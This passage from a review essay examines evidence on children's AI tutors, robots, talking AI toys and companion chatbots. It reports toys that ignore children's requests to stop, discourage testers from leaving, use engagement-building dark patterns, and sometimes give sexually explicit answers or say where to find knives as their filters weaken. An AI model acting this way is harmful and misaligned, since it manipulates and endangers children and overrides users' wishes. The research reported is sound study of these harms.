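Set activities could also matter. iCub and Cozmo drilled the same skills that the researchers then tested, while Qrobot mostly told stories, played music and ran quizzes. A 30-minute limit also leaves the rest of the day free for time with people, whereas Qrobot was available whenever the child wanted it.

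The Qrobot researchers compared family life with and without a robot at home. The therapy trials compared one kind of session with another, and the robot stayed at the clinic when the child went home. A clinic robot can't take up a child's time at home, so those trials could not have detected the harm that the withdrawal trial points to, and they aren't evidence against it.

None of this is proof, because the trials also differ in the children's ages, the robots and the tests. To check directly, researchers could give some Qrobot families a daily game to play with the child and the robot, and let the other families use the robot as they like.

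### Designs that lead back to people

Meng and colleagues draw design proposals from their results, and three of them follow closely from the comparison above.

The first is to build activities that need a third person. The robot might alternate turns between the child and a parent, or ask the child to find something out from a sister. The Jibo prototype had one such game, Rocket. One player built a rocket on the screen while the other looked away, then explained to the other how to rebuild it. The robot kept time and encouraged them, but the child could win only by communicating clearly with another person.

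This idea has the most support, which comes from the Jibo and reading studies. But neither study compared an activity that needs a parent with the same activity played alone, so we can only infer that the third person helps. Having other people around a robot is also not always enough, since the Qrobot family that tried this with another child saw no lasting effect.

A smaller step is a handoff, in which the robot ends an activity by sending the child to someone with a task such as "Ask someone how they feel today". A quiz about faces would then end with the child talking to a real person. The Jibo prototype used its gaze for a modest version of this. It looked at the screen to draw the child's attention there, then turned towards the caregiver to encourage the child to do the same. The researchers tested this only as part of the whole intervention. Meng and colleagues' spoken handoffs have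 not been tested.

Planned fading means gradually shortening the sessions, having the robot talk less, and leaving pauses in which the child might turn to a parent for help. None of these trials tested planned fading. The Jibo prototype was removed all at once after 30 days, and the children lost about half of their gain in the following month. A gradual removal might have preserved more of the gain, or the children might have needed more practice. A trial comparing sudden and gradual removal would help distinguish between these explanations.

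Fading may also have a downside for children who use a robot to calm down. Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot could start a breathing exercise and a parent could then take over, but this is also untested. If a child relaxes with Qrobot because it is not a person, handing the exercise to a parent may not work.

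## Do children learn more from the AI tutors and apps they like most?

Children do not reliably learn more from the AI tutors and apps they like most. They tend to learn more when they enjoy the lesson itself, such as talking about a story. If they enjoy something other than the lesson, or enjoy having the work done for them, they can like a product more but learn no more from it, or even learn less. Much of the evidence comes from storybook apps, a school robot and teenagers using a maths chatbot, because there is still little evidence on AI tutors for younger children.

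### Twenty-five children and three revision programs

*All work and no play*, the 2006 study of school revision software, measured fun, usability and learning separately in the same 25 children. They came from one class in the north of England, and the three programs prepared them for national science tests. *Evaluating Usability, Fun and Learning in Educational Software for Children*, an earlier account by Sim, MacFarlane and Horton (2005), describes a Latin square design, in which each program came first for some children, second for others and third for the rest, so the order didn't favor any of them. The children took tests before and after, observers noted signs of fun and of trouble with the software, and the children ranked the programs.

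*All work and no play* reports that learning did not correlate with fun or with usability. Observed fun and observed usability did correlate with each other, so the children who looked happy tended to be the ones who could work the program.

This is only weak evidence that fun and learning are unrelated. With 25 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about seven times in ten.

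The learning scores were also poor. Besides the trouble with the program that drew its questions at random, each session was so short that a test could cover only a sliver of the science curriculum. Noise in either score shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fun score × reliability of learning score).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If it were 0.5 for both scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25, well short of significance. The programs may also have taught children little, which would leave little learning for enjoyment to correlate with. *All work and no play* describes them as mostly multiple-choice questions with little explanation of wrong answers. A longer study would have had a different problem, because children also learn science from books and lessons between sessions.

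The fun scores are also open to some doubt. *Assessing usability and fun in educational software* (MacFarlane, Sim and Horton, 2005) compared what observers saw with what 25 children of the same age said. Fun correlated with usability within each set of ratings, but the observers' ratings had no significant correlation with the children's. So even if fun did predict learning, it would matter whose ratings a researcher used.

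### Attention in the wrong place

An appealing feature can distract a child from what the product is supposed to teach. Digital storybooks are useful evidence here because researchers have often compared them with the same story told in the ordinary way. In 2012, the Joan Ganz Cooney Center looked at 137 of the most popular American e-books for young children. Three-quarters had hotspots, places in a picture that play a sound or animation when touched, but only about a fifth of the hotspots related to the story.

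*Benefits and Pitfalls of Multimedia and Interactive Features in Technology-Enhanced Storybooks* (Takacs, Swart and Bus, 2015) combined 43 studies, with 2,147 children aged 3 to 10, that compared technology-enhanced stories with more traditional tellings, such as an adult reading from a picture book. Stories with animation, music or sound effects but no interactive features improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. A child given one of these stories would have about a 61% chance of understanding it better than a child given the traditional version. When the stories also had interactive features, the estimate was −0.14, which is not significantly different from zero. The gap was widest among disadvantaged children, a group that included children from poorer families, children learning a second language and children with learning problems. For them, animation and sound alone improved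 comprehension by 0.66 standard deviations, but stories that also had interactive features produced no gain.

The usual explanation is that a young child can't follow a story and play a game at once. Switching between them uses up working memory, and the child loses track of the story. Children may also just stop listening. Takacs and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who could choose between the narration and the effects spent hardly any time on the narration, although a log of their taps would have recorded a lot of activity.

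The meta-analysis doesn't quite show that the features children like are the ones that hurt learning. It pooled 12 comparisons of how engaged or talkative children were during the story, and the estimate for technology was 0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.74. There were too few comparisons to check whether hotspots made children more engaged. Animated pictures are presumably also part of the appeal, and they helped. For example, an animation that zooms in on the witch while the narrator describes her keeps the child's attention on the story.

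The figures for interactive features also come mostly from comparing one set of studies with another, and the books differed in other ways. Two of the studies tested different versions against the same kind of control, and they found opposite effects. In one, with only 16 children per group, children with a basic e-book understood the story slightly better than children with a print book (0.17), while children with an enhanced version, which mixed relevant and irrelevant extras, did much worse (−0.81). In the other, an animated book with hotspots that explained difficult words did slightly better than the same book without them on comprehension (0.19 against 0.11) and vocabulary (0.13 against −0.18).

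So a hotspot that teaches a word may be fine. Takacs and colleagues found no significant advantage overall for relevant features over irrelevant ones, but they had only 17 comparisons and could have missed a sizeable difference.

A robot tutor has the same problem if the robot is more interesting than the lesson. The best-known example is a small experiment from 2015, long before tutors were built on large language models. In Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme's *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, a humanoid robot called Nao taught prime numbers to children aged 7 and 8 at a British primary school. A sociable version of the robot used the child's name, looked at the child and waved as it said hello. The other version looked away, repeated itself and waved mid-sentence. A third group got the lesson from a touchscreen alone.

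During the lesson on primes, children looked at the sociable robot for 27 seconds of every minute and at the awkward one for 17. The worked examples were on the screen, so the children spent some of that time looking in the wrong place. They sorted 12 numbers into "prime" and "not prime" before and after the lesson.

| Teacher | Children | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 |
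| Awkward robot | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 |
| Screen only | 11 | 5.91 | 7.36 |

Only the gain with the awkward robot was statistically significant, and Kennedy and colleagues concluded that social behaviour can harm learning. But they did not test whether the two gains differed from each other, and a difference in significance doesn't show that they did. Children gained 2.2 questions with the awkward robot and 1.3 with the sociable one. The paper's figures imply a difference of about 0.85 of a question, with a margin of error of about 2.4 either way. We might expect that much uncertainty from groups of 11 and 12 children taking a test on which a child who guesses will score about 6, give or take nearly 2. The robots also differed in more than sociability. The awkward one gave every child four reminders of the division lessons, while the sociable one gave a reminder only after a mistake, or about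 half as many.

In the experiment, children paid more attention to the sociable robot but did not learn detectably more from it. Although the adults had told them several times that the robot was a teacher, most children who met it said afterwards that it was like something else, usually a friend.

Later work from the same group was more favourable to friendly robots. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) put robots in classrooms for longer and found that children learned more of a new subject from a robot that personalised its behaviour. They also found some evidence that children accepted this robot more readily, so appeal and learning seem to have risen together. Kennedy (2017), in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, concluded that behaviours which create a sense of closeness generally tend to help learning, provided that the robot's social cues are balanced and fit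 together. The 2015 result is therefore a decent reason not to treat gaze as a measure of teaching, but it gives little support for making robots less friendly.

### Help that does the thinking

An AI tutor can also keep a pupil focused on the right problem and then solve it for her. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils were teenagers in grades 9 to 11, so the results may not apply to a seven-year-old.

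Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher first went over a topic on the board. The pupils then practised with one of three kinds of help, depending on their class. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with two safeguards. Teachers had supplied the correct solution and common mistakes for every problem, and the model was instructed to give hints and never the full answer. Finally, all the pupils took an exam without laptops or books, on problems very like the ones they had practised.

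The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, gives scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with books and notes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged. The 17% drop is about 5 points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The exam result for GPT Tutor is more precise and rules out a gain of much more than 2 points, so the product added almost nothing that pupils could use without it.

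Both tutors were highly effective in the ISO sense if the goal was to get the worksheet right, but they look much less effective if the goal was to know the maths an hour later.

Bastani and colleagues blame copying. The most common message that pupils sent to GPT Base was some version of "What is the answer?" In 2023, GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and its mistakes lowered practice scores on the problems it got wrong. But mistakes in reasoning, the much more common kind, did not detectably lower scores on the matching exam problems, although we would expect them to if pupils had studied and learned the faulty method. Pupils seem to have copied the answers without taking in much of the solutions, good or bad. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes copying more tempting.

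The pupils misjudged how the AI tutors affected their learning. After each exam, they rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did worse than the pupils with books, but did not feel that they had learned less or performed worse. Those with GPT Tutor did no better than the pupils with books, but thought that they had, and they rated the practice session as more useful. These were teenagers who had sat the exam minutes earlier, so young children's tendency to give high ratings doesn't fully explain the error. Getting problems right feels like learning, and a tutor can help pupils get problems right without helping them learn more.

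Bastani and colleagues also asked how many minutes of exam time the pupils would give up to have the AI's help. Pupils with GPT Tutor offered 3.7 minutes more than pupils without AI, which the paper treats as a sign that they may overvalue it. I think this is too harsh on the pupils, because someone who scores 65 with help and 32 without is right to give up a few minutes of a test for it.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which access to a language model had no effect on learning overall. Exploratory analyses and a field study suggested that the effect depended on how students used the model. Students who let it do part of the work, for example by generating solutions to exercises, covered more topics but understood each one less. Counting the topics covered would have made these students look like the best learners.

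### Talking about the story

The most encouraging evidence for engagement comes from *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (Ying Xu and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 117 children aged 3 to 6 listened to a storybook read by either an adult or a conversational agent, a program that talks and listens like a smart speaker. Half of the readers of each kind only read the story. The other half also talked with the child about it along the way, which teachers call dialogic reading.

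Children understood the story better when the reader talked with them about it, and the agent provided the same benefits as a human partner. The agent also led children to make more remarks about the story and fewer unrelated ones.

Engagement in this study meant making relevant remarks about the story, not minutes spent, smiles or a wish to do it again. A child who answers "because the bear is scared" has had to follow the plot, remember it and put it into words, so this kind of engagement is itself part of the learning. Another child might enjoy herself more by shouting at the speaker to make it say something silly, but her remarks would have counted as irrelevant.

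This may also explain why an agent's questions helped when so many hotspots didn't, even though both are interactive. A hotspot usually rewards a tap, which a child can make without listening to the story, but a question about the bear is hard to answer without listening.

The evidence that the agent improved comprehension is stronger than the evidence that it did so through engagement. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned children to conversation or plain reading, so the better comprehension is a real effect of the conversation. But they could not randomly assign how much each child said about the story. Children who understand a story have more to say about it, so better comprehension probably caused some of the talk. The experiment also covered only a reading session, so it doesn't show whether children would keep answering once the novelty had gone.

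### The 5 percent problem

In schools, many pupils barely use these products. Laurence Holt, an adviser at the education non-profit XQ Institute, named this problem in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). Makers of online maths programs had published impressive results, but only for "students who used the program as recommended".

| Program | Reported gain for recommended users (standard deviations) |
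|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.26 |
| i-Ready | 0.22 |
| DreamBox | 0.20 |
| IXL | 0.14 |

Khan Academy recommended that pupils use its program for at least 30 minutes a week. In its study of 99 school districts, 4.7% of pupils did. Holt says the share is similarly low for the other programs.

Suppose the program caused the whole gain of 0.26 standard deviations among the 4.7% of pupils the headline figure covers, and the other 95.3% gained nothing. The average gain across all pupils would then be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for a school to notice. If the other pupils gained 0.05 each, the average would be about 0.06. A school can't tell from the headline figure which average to expect, because the average depends almost entirely on the pupils that figure leaves out.

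The 0.26 may also be too high, since pupils who follow the recommendation tend to be keener to begin with. One study of Zearn, another maths program, found that its heaviest users in Washington, DC were more likely to come from well-off areas, though the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern of this kind. American rules for spending federal money in low-performing schools don't help much, because they require evidence from at least 300 pupils but not the share of pupils that the 300 represent. At Khan Academy's rate, a company could find 300 pupils who used its product as recommended among about 6,400, and leave the other 6,100 out of its report.

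Practice is still useful. Holt quotes the learning researcher Ken Koedinger on the solid evidence that more practice leads directly to more learning, and Korbey (2025) reports that most pupils don't get enough practice in maths. The 5 percent problem is partly a failure of engagement, and a program that got the other 95% to practise might do a lot of good.

The minutes pupils spend on an app in a school program are a poor measure of how much they like it. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use had more to do with teachers and schools than with what pupils preferred. If a teacher sets aside half an hour every Tuesday, pupils log that time whether or not they enjoy it. This makes it less likely that the gains makers report for heavy users are due to keen pupils, and more likely that they are due to well-organised teachers.

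Some of the low use also comes from bad usability. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the education research organisation WestEd, watched a seventh-grader try to answer a question that told her to "isolate the variable" using "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". The girl didn't know what the question meant and the program gave her no way to look it up, so she clicked each answer in turn. In another class, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and took points off. Usability testing would have caught both faults, and fixing them would probably help children learn.

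### Where use and test results agree

Usage logs and exam scores from Bastani and colleagues' trial show that, of the two tutors, the one pupils used more also left them with better exam scores. Pupils sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, and spent 13% more time with it. Their messages to GPT Tutor also improved, and by the fourth session they most often opened a conversation by proposing an answer, while pupils with GPT Base were still asking for one.

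A school could have used the logs to pick the better of the two, but not to find out that GPT Tutor was no better than a textbook, because the pupils with textbooks sent no messages.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from an experiment on mastery-based maths practice, in which students aim to get three answers in a row right. The mastery format got more students to three in a row, but by itself it did not improve their scores on a later test. Adding AI help to the format did raise later scores, but the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material from the first exercise, which the students had practised. Progress inside the program would have looked good in both versions, so it was not a reliable sign of later learning.

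Spending less time on schoolwork can be a sign that students are learning less. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that students use generative AI to skip the mental work that learning requires. A school that counted finished assignments would have been pleased with these students, even though the shorter time they spent was a reason to worry.

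There is much less evidence for primary school children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with ChatGPT-MWPS, a system that adapts its help to the child. It also says that young children are still learning to judge their own understanding, so they may be even less likely than teenagers to question what a chatbot tells them. If 15-year-olds can't tell that a tutor has taught them nothing, an eight-year-old's opinion that it "helps me learn" needs to be checked against a test of what the child has learned.

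## What do talking AI toys change in young children's play and family talk?

Talking AI toys make play more like a conversation, and the toy often leads it. In the few small studies so far, children liked the toys and many treated them as friends, but children struggled to interrupt the toys, draw them into pretend play or make them stop. No published trial seems to have measured what children gain or lose by having one at home. The best evidence on family talk comes from studies of older electronic toys, which found that parents talked less while playing with them.

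### How the toys keep a conversation going

Older talking toys worked from a script. Hello Barbie recognised a child's speech and picked a reply from more than 8,000 recorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). A generative AI toy sends the child's words to a large language model, along with a description of the toy's character and the conversation so far, and the model composes a reply for the toy to speak. The child can therefore bring up anything, from dinosaurs to a fight at nursery. Many toys also remember earlier conversations, use the child's name, and end their turns by suggesting a game or asking what to do next.

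Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* describes memory, frequent use of the child's name, excitement about the child's day and apparent empathy as attachment-building features deliberately used to increase engagement. Some toys add virtual coins and gems. Some also cap free use at 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day, which gives parents a reason to pay once their child is attached to the toy.

These features plausibly raise use, but no study seems to have compared how long children play with a toy that has memory and how long other children play with the same toy without it. The closest evidence comes from other products. Adults found warmer chatbots more engaging, and autoplay kept preschoolers watching videos for longer. A toy that follows every answer with another question works much like autoplay, so prompts to continue are probably the most reliable way to lengthen a session. Memory and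 a personal tone seem more likely to bring a child back the next day. Open speech could raise use by giving the child more to talk about, or lower it by giving the toy more chances to misunderstand.

In the Public Interest Research Group's 2025 tests, quoted by FlowingData (2025), when testers said they had to go, two toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

### Eight children and three toys that would not stop

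In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo, Grem and Grok, three soft toys made by Curio. The children belonged to a group that designs technology with researchers at the University of Washington. In each of two sessions in October 2025, they spent 45 minutes playing with the toys in small groups and completing comic strips about what might happen next.

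The children first got to know the toys by asking for their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them hugged it. The same girl was disappointed to learn that Gabbo had no phone number. An observer counting smiles in those first minutes would have rated the toys highly.

The children also tried to control the toys. The phrase for ending a conversation was "go to sleep", but a boy called Elias in the paper said "go to bed", then tried other wordings while the toy kept suggesting things to do. He needed an adult's help to switch it off, and complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When toys played songs the children disliked, they asked for another one, repeated "stop", and said "go to sleep" more and more loudly. One group also shook their toy and banged on it.

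Children's attempts to interrupt also failed, because the toys often kept talking. When one girl asked Grem to continue a story, it stayed silent or said again, "What would you like to do today?" Two boys thought Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, interrupted less and responded faster than their toy. They also accused the toy of "advertising" when it directed them to Curio's app.

A child who tells a toy six times to stop has taken six turns in the conversation. Counts of turns or minutes would therefore rise as she got more annoyed, although anyone who read the transcript or watched the video would see that she wanted the toy to stop. A usability test could also reveal that the toy doesn't stop when told, but only if the evaluator made stopping it one of the tasks.

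Some of the children eventually insulted the toys, calling them "ugly", "dumb" and "evil", and one joked about throwing hers in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues worry that this could teach children that such treatment has no consequences, whereas a human playmate would object or walk off. The worry is reasonable, but they also cite research showing that pretend aggression and breaking toys are ordinary parts of play. Nobody checked whether these children were ruder to people afterwards.

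The study is good evidence that these faults exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because it included only a few children, who were used to giving opinions on technology and tried only one brand. Each comic strip stopped just after something had gone wrong, such as the toy giving away a secret, so the angry endings that some children drew don't show how often a toy would anger them at home. We also don't know whether frustration would shorten play over several weeks. Jason Yip, a co-author, told UW News in *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that researchers don't know how long children will want to play with these toys.

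### Toys that children designed themselves

If children dislike being led, letting them decide how the toy behaves might help. Xiao and colleagues tried this with 76 children aged 7 to 9 in a two-week, teacher-led workshop across five primary schools. Each child uploaded a picture of a familiar toy to a program called ToyTalk, answered questions such as what the toy's job was, and set its personality, rules and voice. The child then talked or typed to the toy on a screen.

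The children mostly designed kind characters with supportive roles and rules about how to treat others. These designs may reflect what seven-year-olds want from a toy, or what they write when a teacher is present. In conversation, the children most often tested who the toy was and what it knew, but they also tested its memory, abilities and relationships.

When the toy didn't behave as children expected, they typically corrected it, kept trying and tested it again. Few went back to change its settings, although they could at any time. Giving children control of a toy's character may therefore help less than its designers hope, at least if the controls are on a separate screen.

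As in Washington, failure often led to more talk. Some of that talk may be useful, because a child who corrects a toy has to explain what she meant and may learn not to believe everything it tells her. But the program let teachers insert factual errors, so for some children spotting mistakes may have been part of the lesson. It is not clear that they would look for mistakes when using a toy in their bedroom.

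### Pretend presents and real sadness

Younger children have different problems with the same toy. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a project on children up to age five. Researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, and had the children draw to help them talk. Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* reports that the team found only seven earlier studies on such toys, all from 2019 to 2022.

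Gabbo responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another child told it to go to sleep, it said it did not sleep. An ordinary teddy bear can't interrupt the game this way, because the child supplies both sides of the conversation. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and a toy that can contradict the child contributes more than 10% of the play.

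Gabbo also handled feelings badly. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", the toy misheard, described itself as a happy little bot and proposed to keep the fun going. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. Such a shift away from adults would be harmful, but the researchers observed only single play sessions and could not tell whether children went to their parents less at home.

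Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and ignored interruptions. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint that seems to describe the same play sessions, reports that children wanted to include other people in their play and that the toy handled this poorly. If a toy only works well with one speaker, a parent who wants the game to go smoothly has a reason to keep quiet. The home robots, by contrast, prompted parents and children to talk.

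Children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and some said they loved it. Goodacre points out that this may just reflect a vivid imagination. Young children also kiss toys that cannot talk, so researchers would need to compare Gabbo with the same toy switched off to measure what the AI adds to their affection.

According to Dezeen (2026), the Cambridge report recommends avoiding "dark patterns" and similar techniques that keep young children using a toy. Designers could apply this to small details, such as whether the toy falls silent after it answers a question.

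### What adults find when they test the toys

Product tests examine toys rather than their effects on children. Common Sense Media's researchers tested Grem, Miko 3 and Bondu for *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a longer version of *AI Toys*, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked set questions and played freely. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including content about drugs and self-harm, risky advice and unsafe role-play.

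A child would not necessarily hear something unsuitable in 27% of replies, because the testers deliberately raised difficult subjects. The assessment itself contains a figure that suggests the everyday rate is lower. In a national poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that "the actual rate is much higher", but the poll counted families and the test counted replies. If 27% of ordinary replies were unsuitable, and each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance that a child would hear at least one in ten replies would be

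1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The 27% is better read as a sign of how well the toys handle risky topics. If it applied to all conversations, nearly every family would have met the problem on the first day. Parents do miss things, and a third were unsure whether it had happened, but it is hard to believe that they missed this much.

The assessment also claims more about displaced play than its evidence supports. In the poll, 63% of parents expected AI toys to affect traditional play time, and Common Sense Media states that its testing confirmed this concern. Adults who talk to a toy at work can establish that it remembers a name, freezes mid-sentence or directs the user to paid videos, but not that it reduces children's traditional play. That would require observing children with and without the toy. The advice to avoid these toys for children of five and under may still be a sensible precaution, given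 how little anyone knows, but it is not based on measured harm.

In the newest tests, from November 2026, the Public Interest Research Group examined seven chatbot toys. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. For these two toys, at least, a feature that keeps a child talking also makes the filters more likely to fail.

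Companies can fix this kind of fault. FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma bear after the 2025 tests, and its current version cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. But the Alilo bunny failed for the second year running.

On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show that they are safe. Ten days later, Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks, as Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. A toy could still replace a bedtime story even if it passed every check on what it says.

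### How parents talk around noisy toys

To measure that kind of loss, researchers have to listen to the family as well as the toy. Anna Sosa did this in an experiment with 26 parents and their infants aged 10 to 16 months, which Nir and Domino (2016) summarise in *Type of Toy and Quantity and Quality of Parent-Infant Communication*. Each pair played at home with electronic toys, traditional toys and books, for two 15-minute sessions with each, while a device recorded their speech. Because every family used all three, differences in how much parents usually talk could not bias the comparison.

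| Per minute | Electronic toys | Traditional toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's words | 39.6 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| Parent's words specific to the toys' or books' content | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Parents said about 590 words per 15 minutes when playing with electronic toys, compared with 830 with traditional toys and 1,000 with books. With electronic toys, parents also responded less often to their infants, and the pairs took fewer conversational turns. The infants made 2.9 sounds a minute with electronic toys, compared with 3.9 with books.

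The most worrying loss is in conversational turns between adults and children. *Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* cites research in which these turns at 18 to 24 months predicted language and thinking skills at school age. Some of that link could be due to other differences between talkative families and quieter ones. Sosa's experiment also did not follow the infants to see whether their language suffered.

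Venker and Johnson (2022), in *Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language*, found a similar drop in the speech of older children. They had 28 children aged 2 to 5, half of them autistic, play with a parent for ten minutes with each of two closely matched sets of toys. For example, one set had a barn that talked and lit up, and the other had a barn that did neither. With the electronic set, typically developing children spoke 5.3 times a minute instead of 7.7, and autistic children 2.2 times instead of 3.1. The noise often left the children little chance to speak. Venker and Johnson also cite several other studies in which parents spoke less, or less responsively, with electronic toys, and one that seems not to fit this pattern.

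No one appears to have repeated these experiments with generative AI toys. Unlike a toy that sings over a child, an AI toy can ask her a question and wait, so it might well increase how much she speaks. Her parent could still speak less, and a study that counted only the child's words would then show a gain even though she and her parent talked less with each other. Curio's toys tended to keep talking when someone interrupted, much like the older toys, which is a reason to expect some of the same loss.

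Sosa's numbers also come from sessions in which a parent sat on the floor and played. At home, if an AI toy replaces 15 minutes of a parent reading a picture book to an infant, and the parent leaves the room, the infant hears about 1,000 fewer words from the parent. If the child would otherwise have played alone with blocks, the toy doesn't reduce parental talk.

### Practice in conversation

A talking machine can get a small child to talk more. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reviews experiments in which two-year-olds talked with a toy robot. The children stayed on a topic longer when the robot repeated what they had said and built on it, and they continued a topic more often when its replies were relevant.

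A language model is well suited to building on what a child says, and it can keep talking about diggers for as long as the child wants. But the gain in those experiments came from staying on the subject, which Gabbo failed to do with the imaginary present and the sad three-year-old. Better speech recognition would probably help, since mishearing seems to cause some of the trouble, and so would making the toy wait a little longer before it changes the subject.

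Most parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could help children's communication skills. Their view deserves some weight because early-years staff know how children learn to talk, but for now it is a prediction about toys that might exist.

AI can also help with pretend play without being the child's playmate. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI gave parents ideas for playing with their preschool children. The parent then does the pretending and can accept an imaginary present from the child.

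Practice with a toy may help most when a child finds people daunting. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a social robot, but that they still need to be able to read in front of people. The same applies to conversation, and no study has yet tested whether a child who chats easily with an AI toy later talks more to other children.

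## Does heavy use of companion chatbots go with poorer social lives?

People who use companion chatbots heavily tend to spend less time with other people and report lower well-being. The links are small, and no study has shown that the chatbots are the cause. In some short experiments, talking to a companion chatbot made people less lonely.

Most of this evidence comes from adults, and some from teenagers, using services that companies often did not design for children. The average participant in the main experiments was about 40. The tactics are the main thing that also applies to a seven-year-old. A toy could just as easily use a line that keeps a 40-year-old in a conversation she is trying to leave, and a child has had less practice at leaving. The effect sizes don't apply to children, who are still learning how friendships work. That could make the effects larger, but parents can also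 put the chatbot away.

### Lonely young people and AI friends

Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

About 93% of everyone surveyed, though, had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, they would make up only 7 of every 33 users, so nearly four in five users must have had such a friendship.

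The loneliness may have come first, as anxiety did in the adolescents who later came to depend on AI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that AI companions have no effect on anyone. If 100 of the lonely people and 230 of the other 800 try one, then 100 of the 330 users (30%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 670 non-users (15%). Users are twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companions had no effect. These numbers are invented, apart from the 33% who try a companion, but a survey taken at one time can't rule this explanation out.

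The survey also found that online contact with other people adds to in-person relationships more often than it replaces them, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026). That is reassuring about messaging apps, but it may not apply to AI, because friends who message each other can also arrange to meet, which isn't possible with a chatbot.

Far more teenagers have tried an AI companion than use one heavily. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion but only 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. That figure is more relevant than any count of users to the worry that teenagers will turn to AI instead of people.

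### A year with Character.AI

Following the same people over time should help separate causes from effects. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, aged 18 to 90, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured three aspects of chatbot use: intensity (daily time and how much the chatbots had become part of a person's routine), use for companionship, and willingness to share personal matters.

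People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense in the first survey had use about 0.43 standard deviations more intense in the second, after adjustment for factors such as age and relationship status. They also later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. Some people may therefore drift into using chatbots for companionship without having sought it, although the same pattern would appear if they had always been inclined that way.

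Early chatbot use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Its links with lower well-being were indirect, through use at the time of the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensely at that point also spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (coefficient about 0.15).

Multiplying the two coefficients gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

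−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.025.

Statisticians call this a mediation analysis, because it asks whether a third quantity, the mediator, carries the effect of one thing on another. The results for all three measures of use look like this:

| Chatbot use at second survey | Link with well-being through in-person contact | Remaining link |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.02 | −0.06 |
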